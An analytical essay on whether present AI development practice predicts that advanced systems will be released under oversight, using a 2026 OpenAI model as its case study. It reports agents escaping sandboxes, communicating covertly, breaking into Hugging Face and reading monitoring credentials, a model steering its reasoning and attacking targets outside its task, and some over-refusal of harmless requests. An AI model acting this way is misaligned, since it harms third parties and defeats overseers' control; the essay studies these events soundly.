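# How far present-day AI development practice predicts how advanced systems will be built and controlled

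## What do developers control when they build and release an AI system today?

Forecasts about advanced AI usually depend on assumptions about how people will build it and who will control it. Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed skilled humans across most intellectual work, which many writers call general AI or AGI. A common assumption is that development will continue much as it does now. In 2026 the leading developers train large neural networks on data they have chosen, test them, add filters and monitors, and release them in stages under written rules. Some forecasters infer that far more capable systems will also reach the public under supervision. Others object that nobody knows which methods will produce advanced AI, that the controls will fail, or that companies will abandon them.

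Developers control some parts of building and releasing an AI system closely and others hardly at all. The process runs from data collection through training, testing and internal use to release and later updates. Developers exercise input control by choosing what a system learns from and what information, tools and network access it gets. They exercise output control through training, filters and monitoring that limit what it says or does. OpenAI has documented one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, in enough detail for an outsider to follow it through most of these stages.

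### From raw data to a trained network

The developer first decides which text, code and images to train on and what to filter out. Outsiders learn little about these choices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes the data in one sentence, as diverse datasets that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI also partly credits the make-up of the data for better alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend), but doesn't describe what it changed. Even inside the company, nobody can read a dataset this large or predict which documents will produce which behaviour.

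Pre-training comes next. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimisation algorithm then nudges the parameters so as to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

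where $x_t$ is the token that really came next and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The developer picks the network's design and size, the computing budget and this objective, and it can watch the loss fall. Nobody writes a rule for chemistry or for tact. Whatever helps the network predict text ends up in the parameters, in a form that researchers can so far decipher only in fragments. An engineer who dislikes what a conventional program does can find the responsible line and change it. With a trained network she has to alter the training, or put something around the network, and then test whether the behaviour moved.

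After pre-training, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. Developers change this through post-training, which usually begins with human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to assign each answer a score $r$ so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer then trains the main network to produce answers that score highly. The developer decides what to tell the raters and which written principles to apply (OpenAI publishes its own as the Model Spec), but it cannot insert a value directly. Training rewards answers that look right to a rater, and a network can learn to exploit the rater's mistakes. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists this among the problems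 its research aims to prevent.

The later part of post-training is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning in text) before it answers, and an automatic grader rewards success. The developer chooses the tasks and the grader but not the strategies that earn the reward, and some side effects are unexpected. OpenAI found that Astra could shape its chain of thought when asked far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that this ability grew during reinforcement learning. The company regards the ability as undesirable because monitors can place less trust in visible reasoning that the model can steer. It was fairly confident that it had not caused the change by grading the reasoning directly, and it was still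 looking for the cause when it released the model.

Training also tends to change several behaviours at once. On OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, compared with 94.3% for Sol, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. In a simulation built from 54,218 past coding tasks at the company, flags for serious misbehaviour fell from 73 to 34, but flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent. These are good trades by most standards, though OpenAI measured them afterwards, on tests it designed itself.

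### Tests, internal use and release

Developers run two kinds of test on the finished network. Capability tests show what a system can do when someone pushes it hard, and safety tests show what it tends to do. A capability score can understate or overstate a system's ability. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or a longer run might bring out more. But on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest effort setting. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and broke in with that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended.

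Safety tests are also less reliable because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra and found that, at one high-effort setting, the model's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

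Internal deployment, the use of a system inside the company that built it, often starts well before the public hears of the model. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the stored parameters and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. The company restricted use at first and monitored every session in which the model could use tools, with an alarm that paged a human. Outsiders rely almost entirely on the company's own account for this.

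OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the most recent account of these arrangements. It divides the pipeline into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances. In the research stage, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside nested layers of isolation, because it cannot yet count on their alignment. Once employees start using a model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring at this stage.

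Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several tiers of that monitoring. Probes look for telltale patterns in the network's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the whole transcript and decide whether to call a person. IT之家 reports that a central stop control can also cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds. The control is part of the computing infrastructure, so it works whether or not the team running the job has built its own off switch. OpenAI put much of this in place after July 2026, when its agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

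A developer releases a system by giving outsiders access to it, either as a hosted service or by publishing the weights. With a hosted service, the network stays on the developer's computers and every request passes through them, so the developer can filter or log requests, suspend a customer, or stop serving the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. Developers usually release hosted systems in stages, first to selected testers, then to paying customers, then to everyone. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and defends it by arguing that AI progress is gradual enough for the company to learn from each system how to make the next one safe. That argument holds only as long as the next system resembles the last one, and OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

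How much a developer can see after release depends partly on how customers access the model. Astra's system card describes a set of filters for misuse. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower reasoning model checks those against a list of forbidden help and blocks any matches. A separate monitor checks whether the model itself is overstepping its instructions. It runs alongside the agent's work, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor reacts. OpenAI does not apply this monitor to one of its programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On another, some requests arrive without a lasting identifier, so the monitor can check them individually but cannot combine them into a full record or automatically pause the conversation. Withdrawing a hosted model is technically simple, but it does not undo what customers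 have already done with it.

### Control, oversight and safety

For a forecast, the relevant sense of oversight is the ability of responsible people to observe what a system does and to restrict, correct or withdraw it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses the word more narrowly and distinguishes it from control. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures before or during use. Examples are a sandbox (a sealed computing environment), a refusal trained into the model, or a person who must approve each action. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of management and policy, through measures such as audits, incident reports and liability, which find failures, repair them or give someone a reason to prevent the next one. The paper uses "supervision" to cover both, which is close to oversight in the broad sense.

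The distinction between control and oversight has some uses. Under it, red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before launch to find its weaknesses, counts as oversight, and it prevents nothing until someone fixes those weaknesses. Training on human feedback counts as control exercised in advance. If a user later retrains the model to remove its refusals, a control has failed, which is different from never having had one.

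Manheim and Homewood also argue that each form of supervision has preconditions that often go unmet. Control requires either a clear statement of what the system may do or a person who can judge in real time. They draw on control theory, in which a controller needs a known system and enough feedback, and point out that a general-purpose agent in an open-ended setting provides neither in full. Oversight requires the ability to detect failures, which a human in the loop does not necessarily have. That person may be giving approval as a formality, or may be approving changes to a large codebase without knowing their effects, which even the code's maintainers do not understand.

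Safety is different from oversight. A system is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to cause serious harm, and an operator can see clearly what a dangerous system is doing. Manheim and Homewood mention the opposite case, a text adventure game that arguably needs no supervision because so little can go wrong. So predicting that companies will release advanced systems under oversight is a much weaker claim than predicting that they will release them safely.

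### How a capability threshold leads to a safeguard

A deployment framework is a developer's written set of rules on which test results require which safeguards before anyone may use or release a system. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

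The thresholds are descriptions in words. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. No single test can show whether a model does either, so the developer has to choose measurable proxies for these abilities and then judge whether the model meets the threshold.

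OpenAI's biology tests of Astra show how much judgement it takes to turn test scores into a risk level. A High rating in biology means, roughly, that a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. To assess this, OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and compares the model with human experts. Astra scored 55.8% on virology questions, compared with about 31% for an expert at the 80th percentile. It scored 41.4% on repairing faulty published protocols, below the expert benchmark of 54%. On a third test, of hands-on knowledge that rarely gets written down, it scored 63.3% against a threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Astra also exceeded the threshold on the fourth test. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, though it suspects that two of the four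 tests have become too easy to be informative. Astra passed none of the four newer tests that OpenAI used for the Critical level, three of which had provisional thresholds that drew on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides when they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, praised the new version's clearer structure but criticized its passages on safeguards for generally stating no level of assurance, which makes the document not much of a commitment. That seems to be an accurate reading of the text. A rule like this requires the company to stop and make a decision at a certain point, but doesn't determine what it must decide.

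The rules are also changing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching the critical levels the company had imagined when writing it. By November OpenAI had added safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It also said that its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board "may" review and oversee decisions about moving a model forward.

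### GPT-6 Astra, from 7 August to 3 September 2026

Astra was the first model OpenAI applied the Critical rule to, and the company published its main decisions as it made them. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

| Date | Stage | OpenAI's decision | Who outside the company could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Testing and internal use | Treat Astra as possibly Critical; pause internal work that lacks stricter security | OpenAI named nobody yet, but promised tests by government agencies and safety organisations |
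| 28 August | Training | Restart a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra, after new security requirements | OpenAI named nobody |
| 1 September | Capability assessment | Designate Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Irregular, a security firm, ran its own attack tests; software maintainers received reports of the flaws |
| 1 to 3 September | Safeguard review | Judge the safeguards sufficient for release | The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio and four private red-teaming firms each tested part of the system |
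| 3 September | Release | Release the model, with advanced cyber work reserved for a small group | Customers and the press could observe the restrictions |

The first decision rested on a few days of results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. OpenAI nonetheless restricted the model's network and tool access, extended monitoring to all its agent work, including training and evaluation, and stopped whatever did not comply. The Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the possible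 Critical capability as reasons for the tighter safeguards. We therefore can't tell how much the written framework would have constrained the company without the break-in.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that by 1 September the company had moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm designation. The strongest evidence came from its own security experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system and supervised only for safety, without offering ideas. According to OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to break out of the protections of a browser build that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It compromised the operating system within 12 hours. In independent tests by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened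 target.

So the designation rests mainly on experiments that outsiders cannot repeat, since OpenAI withheld the product names to protect unpatched systems. That matters little here, because any error would be on the side of caution. It matters more when a company finds that a model falls below a threshold. For example, outsiders would struggle to dispute OpenAI's conclusion that Astra does not reach High in self-improvement, because part of the evidence is that the model resolved 78% of 41 real bugs taken from the company's own research.

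OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient after an internal report, of which the public has a summary, and a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Outside testing also informed the decision. The four red-teaming firms found no jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's refusals) serious enough to meet the agreed criteria. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra attacked open-source software suppliers outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulated hacking runs whose instructions did not mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI published these figures along with its own finding that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It still released the model, on the ground that Astra respects restrictions more reliably than its predecessor.

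OpenAI deliberately released Astra with different levels of access for different users. The Next Web (2026) reported the day after the release that Astra refused to write demonstration exploits and that business customers had no access until an administrator switched it on. OpenAI had warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Approved defenders were to get a more permissive setting called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's measurements, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration exploits under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

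## How does the argument from present practice run?

OpenAI released Astra to the public after tests, internal restrictions and staged access that it had largely planned under written rules. The argument from present practice treats such releases as evidence about systems that don't exist yet. It has four premises and a conclusion.

(1) Developers build and release today's leading systems through controlled pipelines.

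(2) Advanced systems will come from recognisable successors of those pipelines.

(3a) The controls will still work on advanced systems.

(3b) The people who hold the controls will still use them.

Therefore, developers will release advanced systems under oversight.

Premises 3a and 3b nearly amount to the conclusion by themselves. If the controls work and people use them, then somebody can observe, restrict and withdraw an advanced system, whatever developers were doing in 2026. But nobody can check 3a or 3b yet, so the argument uses premises 1 and 2 to make them believable. If controls work now, on systems that developers build in much the same way, that is some reason to expect them to work later. The strength of that reason depends on how well success with today's systems predicts success with much more capable ones, which can't be settled by adding detail about Astra.

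The conclusion also covers everyone who releases such a system. If five companies can build one and only four supervise it properly, the conclusion does not hold for the fifth. So premise 3b has to hold for the least careful developer, not just the typical one.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 would be false if the most capable model of the day were open-weight, meaning that its developer had published the trained parameters, because nobody could withdraw it. Advanced systems might still come from other companies' controlled pipelines. Premise 2, the claim of method continuity, would fail if general AI came from an unfamiliar kind of system that keeps learning while people use it. A company could still isolate that system, log its actions and suspend customers, since those measures depend little on how the system works internally. Premise 3a could fail even if methods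 stayed the same and everyone followed the rules, if a larger network of the familiar kind recognised its tests and behaved well only in them. Premise 3b could fail even if the controls were excellent, because a company that had fallen behind its rivals might skip them.

This makes the argument weaker than it looks. If premise 2 has a probability of 80%, and 3a and 3b each have a probability of 80% given the premises before them, then the probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The conclusion could be somewhat more likely than that, because new controls might replace the ones that stop working.

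### Reasoning forward from how developers work

K. Eric Drexler gives the fullest defence of this way of thinking in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler started from what developers do, whereas much earlier writing on AI risk had pictured advanced AI as a single mind-like agent pursuing its own goals. Developers build systems that perform tasks, such as translating languages or steering cars, and they increasingly use AI to build them. He expected this to lead to "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that together could do almost any task, including developing new systems.

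Drexler had presented the idea a year earlier in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). He asked the audience to think of AI as a process moving forward from the present, and to require that any system they imagined make sense as a product of that process. This test uses method continuity to filter scenarios. Someone who imagines an isolated machine suddenly improving itself has to explain what happened to the research industry around it, which would have had the same techniques and more computers.

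In section 4 of the report, Drexler says he thinks his model both describes how people will develop AI and prescribes how they should. The model describes current development, and he sees no need for a technological break between that and superhuman performance. He recommends that developers stay on this path because separate services can avoid the dangers of one all-purpose agent by competing with and criticising one another. He calls it fortunate that his recommendation matches current practice, since developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits the direction their work is already taking.

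This prescription predicts how AI will be built only if people follow it. Drexler expects them to, because he thinks unified agents would be harder to build, riskier and no more valuable than a collection of services. If he is right, ordinary commercial motives would do much to make premise 3b true. But if customers want general agents, developers would have to give up some sales to follow the safe approach. Companies now sell single models that work as agents across many fields, so developers may already face that choice.

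In Section 35, Drexler argues that we can't predict advanced AI technology in detail, but we can predict that developers will have learned from similar, simpler systems before they build advanced ones. Small successes and failures usually come before large ones. Low-power nuclear chain reactions came before nuclear explosions, and small aircraft crashed before large aircraft did. In AI, programs succeeded and failed at reading handwritten digits, then at labelling photographs, then at recognizing the road for self-driving cars. Researchers pursue surprising abilities, and developers track odd failures. By the time a technology can produce an enormous surprise, it should already have produced several impressive ones, and its builders should know roughly what sort of surprise to expect.

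This seems to me the best argument for premise 3a, because it requires only that current controls fail early and on a small scale, where people can repair them, not that they are already good enough. OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits this pattern. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, restructured its internal research systems, and set teams of its strongest models to search continuously for ways to escape those systems. But OpenAI learned this from an attack on another company's real systems, so the failure was small only in a relative sense.

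Some failures may not appear in weak models, even in a minor form. A model that has no chance of defeating its monitors gains nothing by trying, so a long run of good behaviour from weak models doesn't show whether a stronger one would try. Drexler sees a different difficulty, which is that change could be faster than anything in the record if the computers of the time are already powerful enough for broadly superhuman performance and only the right software is missing. He thinks developers could still avoid unprecedented surprises, but only given "informed caution and a security mindset". In that scenario, his case for 3a, that the controls will work, depends on 3b, that people will bother to use them.

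Section 36 connects good engineering with safety. Developers want their systems to behave predictably. They explore families of designs to learn the limits of each, and they test products on bounded tasks before deploying them. They also build large systems from distinct parts that people can inspect and upgrade. Drexler proposes interim safety guidelines that would largely write down these habits and so place little burden on anyone. He adds that the habits alone do not ensure that developers will avoid the hazards of harder future situations.

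Drexler's warning deserves more room than he gives it. He argues that AI research in 2019 posed no catastrophic risk both because the systems could not do very much and because developers organised the work well. Only the second reason can apply to advanced systems, since their abilities won't be so limited. In cybersecurity, limited ability has arguably stopped providing protection already, given that OpenAI designated Astra Critical. A long record of harmless releases before that point is weak evidence of good practice, because careless practice would have looked nearly as safe for most of those years.

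Drexler also limits whose practice he has in mind. He expects safety researchers to be advising responsible developers specifically. He expects the capacity to build AI to be widely distributed, and he warns that, without systemic constraints, people will be able to build radically unsafe systems or use them for abhorrent purposes. So on his account, the conclusion could hold for the leading companies but not elsewhere.

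### OpenAI's continuous world

OpenAI bases its release policy on similar reasoning. In its 2025 statement on safety and alignment, it says it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a "discontinuous" world, all a developer can do is practise for that moment by treating weak systems as far more dangerous than they appear. OpenAI now views the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Iterative deployment assumes this "continuous" world, where releases help safety because developers learn from them.

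Developers learn from deployment. OpenAI's *language model safety and misuse*, which reviews two years of outside access to GPT-3 and later models, reports that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the case again the day before Astra's release. According to The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman*, he said that the world needs to see how models perform in real use, but conceded that no one fully understands the consequences of such capable AI.

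But by continuity OpenAI means that usefulness grows step by step, whereas premise 2 is about continuity of methods. In the same 2025 statement, OpenAI describes models that reason in a chain of thought as a new paradigm, so by its own account methods can change while progress stays gradual. Developers might also keep their methods and find that one more training run produces a far bigger jump in usefulness than the last.

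OpenAI's example of the discontinuous outlook is GPT-2, a 2019 text generator that the company at first withheld because of worries about malicious use. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the discussions about that release, rejected this account. He said none of the caution rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which is what it now calls iterative deployment. The company's earlier account supports him. In a comment to the US agency NTIA, OpenAI (2024) described a staged release meant to give people time to assess the models, and said it published the full weights after observing no significant misuse.

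The history matters because it affects who bears the burden of proof. If past caution looks like the product of an outdated theory, anyone who wants to delay the next release has to prove that it is dangerous. Brundage feared that OpenAI was setting up such a rule, under which it would dismiss concerns as alarmist and keep releasing systems unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. All four premises could hold under that rule. OpenAI could still observe, restrict and withdraw whatever it released, but it would tend to do so later, after more had gone wrong.

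Other critics doubt that the lessons will transfer. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, and that he was not convinced successive systems would differ so little. Astra's large lead over its predecessor in Irregular's hacking tests gives his doubt some support. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts that AI does not have to jump from useless to self-improving. He argues that safety measures can still stop working between one model and the next, and that on an exponential trend anyone who waits for visible effects will respond too late.

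OpenAI had itself expressed a version of this doubt in an earlier statement of its plans for AGI. It favoured a gradual transition to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right", but it expected that even a transition that began slowly would go quickly in its final stages. It also noted that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly fast. If so, developers would have the least time to learn from each system when the systems mattered most.

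By September 2026 the company was discussing that prospect as a practical matter. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly improve their successors. Pachocki also described modern AI as grown more than designed, so that researchers can study individual mechanisms without being able to explain the whole. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. It warned that, without sufficient safeguards, AI could advance faster than humans can understand or supervise. The resulting systems might be recognisable successors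 of today's, with the same kind of network and training objective, while the people in charge no longer understood how they had come about, in which case premise 2 would be true and premise 3a false.

OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to Brundage's position. In November 2026 it said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards, and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Later that month it published an essay on human control, which The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises. OpenAI proposed there that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. It also conceded that a system far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned, which would make 3a false without any malfunction. On 3b,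 OpenAI said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it asked for shared standards so that cautious laboratories would not lose out.

### Do engineers build safety in?

Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker defends a similar expectation from the history of technology in general. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he argues that AI, once we set the fantasies aside, is like any other technology. People develop it incrementally, design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before use, and keep adjusting it for safety. He adds that advanced societies have acquired a culture of safety, in which governments and engineers use accident statistics to improve regulations, devices and designs. Pinker reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since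 their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

His broader claim is that norms and institutions determine how people use a technology. He points out that rich democracies have long been able to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom, and they haven't done it. This supports premise 3b in particular, because it implies that forecasters should look at the people who control a machine before worrying about what it could do without them.

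Pinker thinks the familiar disaster scenarios are self-refuting. They assume that humans are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and that the AI can work out how to rewire brains but causes havoc through basic misunderstandings. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to add them.

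Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argues that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, so it can hardly be a reason to stop pointing them out. He adds that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. In AI, he thinks the danger comes from the normal way of building systems, which he calls the standard model, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Because nobody can specify the objective completely, a sufficiently capable machine will harm things that people left out. It will also take steps to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. It may well know that people object, but their objections aren't part of its goal.

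Russell's point about safety culture refutes Pinker's advice to worry less but does less to weaken his forecast. Pinker could count Russell among the people whose warnings make technology safer and still predict that such people will succeed. The forecast's bigger weakness is its reliance on accident statistics. These come from technologies that had many separate accidents, all of which society survived, and the dispute is about whether advanced AI belongs in that reference class.

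Events since 2019 have also made the self-refuting scenarios look less absurd. OpenAI did test its agents, and in July 2026 the harm occurred during a test. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra also attacked suppliers outside its assignment. Pinker could fairly reply that more explicit instructions almost eliminated these attacks, but skill at hacking clearly had not come with a reliable sense of what the operator would have wanted. Russell's account is dated too, since developers now train models on human feedback and written principles instead of one objective fixed in advance. But his problem remains, because raters make mistakes that a network can exploit.

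### Method continuity as a reason for alarm

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew the opposite lesson from premise 2 in 2016. He called general AI "prosaic" if people could build it without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, essentially by scaling up and refining known learning methods. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, which was enough for his argument. If so, researchers may already be looking at the kind of system they will have to align, and they can't excuse not knowing how to align it by saying that nobody knows what powerful AI will look like.

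Christiano worried mainly about reinforcement learning, which he thought was the most likely way to train a prosaic system beyond human performance. The method works well when a computer can calculate the reward, which is easy for profit but not for human wishes. He imagined an automated company trained this way to be very good at maximising profit. While such companies are weak, owners and laws can restrain them and everyone may benefit. As they grow stronger, they could also profit by manipulating people or influencing governments, and their owners would have no ready way to train them to serve human interests instead.

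Christiano considered the obvious response, an agreement to deploy only deliberately limited versions of such systems, and saw that anyone who broke it would gain an economic advantage. If the systems were powerful enough, a few defectors might quickly overtake the careful majority. He accepted premise 2 as a serious possibility, denied that anyone had the methods that 3a requires, and expected competition to threaten 3b. He still thought people would probably cope, but he considered the chance of a very bad outcome unreasonably high.

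He also disagreed that developers will learn what they need along the way. By definition, they would learn nothing fundamentally new about intelligence from building a prosaic system. They would gain experimental data, which might make alignment research several times more efficient but would not supply the missing ideas. He did not think researchers should wait for the details either. Suppose the right approach depends on one unknown detail, such as the network's broad architecture, and the most likely option has probability $p$. A researcher can start on that option today, and knowing the answer in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most $1/p$. With $p = 25\%$, the speedup is at most a factor of four, which is useful but not a reason to put off the problem.

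Human feedback gave developers a practical way to train systems on judgements that nobody can reduce to a formula. Drexler's expectation that developers would learn from simpler systems has therefore held up better than Christiano's pessimism might suggest, at least for systems whose work people can still judge. The question remains open for systems that outperform their supervisors. OpenAI believes developers can use increasingly intelligent AI to help align superintelligence, but says this is "not yet proven".

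### What would follow if the argument were sound

If all four premises are true, every advanced system will be under oversight when its developer releases it. But we could infer little from this about internal deployment in the months before release, and we couldn't infer that a release will happen. OpenAI says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit access to trusted users, or release tools and technologies that the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

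Good outcomes would not follow from supervision alone. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of failure: human misuse, misaligned systems and disruption of society. If supervisors act in time, they can cut off a customer they notice preparing an attack or withdraw a model they see misbehaving. They can do much less about disruption, because a system can do what its customers lawfully ask, under close observation, and still increase inequality or social tension.

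The supervisors may also have bad aims. When asked at his 2018 talk whether the big technology companies could get alignment right, Drexler said he worried less about whether organisations would make aligned AI than about whether the organisations themselves were aligned with general goals. In September 2026 Altman named the concentration of power in a single person or company as one of two ways AI could go very badly, according to The Free Press Journal. Effective oversight would not remove that danger, because a company that can direct and correct an advanced system can also use it against everyone else.

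## Do today's controls hold before release?

According to Premise 1, developers build and release today's leading systems through controlled pipelines. OpenAI's handling of Astra supports the claim about release. The claim about building is harder to defend, because a model can affect the outside world well before anyone decides whether to release it.

Developers now train and test models as agents, which run commands, write files and call other programs. A model can't learn to repair software without running it, so in reinforcement learning the developer gives the model a sandbox and scores what it does there. Few sandboxes are completely sealed. Agents need software packages, for example, and usually get them through a service that many sandboxes share. Training involves a huge number of attempts, so if the sandbox has a gap, the model will probably find it, and the grader may reward the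 result.

Capability tests add to the risk before release, because testers have to switch off a model's filters to measure the most it can do. The model may therefore run with fewer safeguards during testing than at any later point, while its developer still knows little about it. Employees then give the model access to real code and company systems during internal deployment.

The written rules only partly cover the stages before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage in July 2026, so a release review would not have covered it.

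### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents had been crossing boundaries for two months before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents that were supposed to be isolated to 12 May, and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert about the agents' communication on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service they were using. The security team repaired the service, removed exposed credentials and let the evaluations resume, but its leaders had not understood that agents were communicating with each other. By 8 July the agents were communicating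 again and had regained access to the internet.

By then OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They already knew how to produce the answers, but they expected an automatic grader to check how they had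 obtained them. They entered Hugging Face mainly to learn about that grader. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

According to Axios's account of OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They also got into a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and an account on another service that OpenAI did not name. They gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

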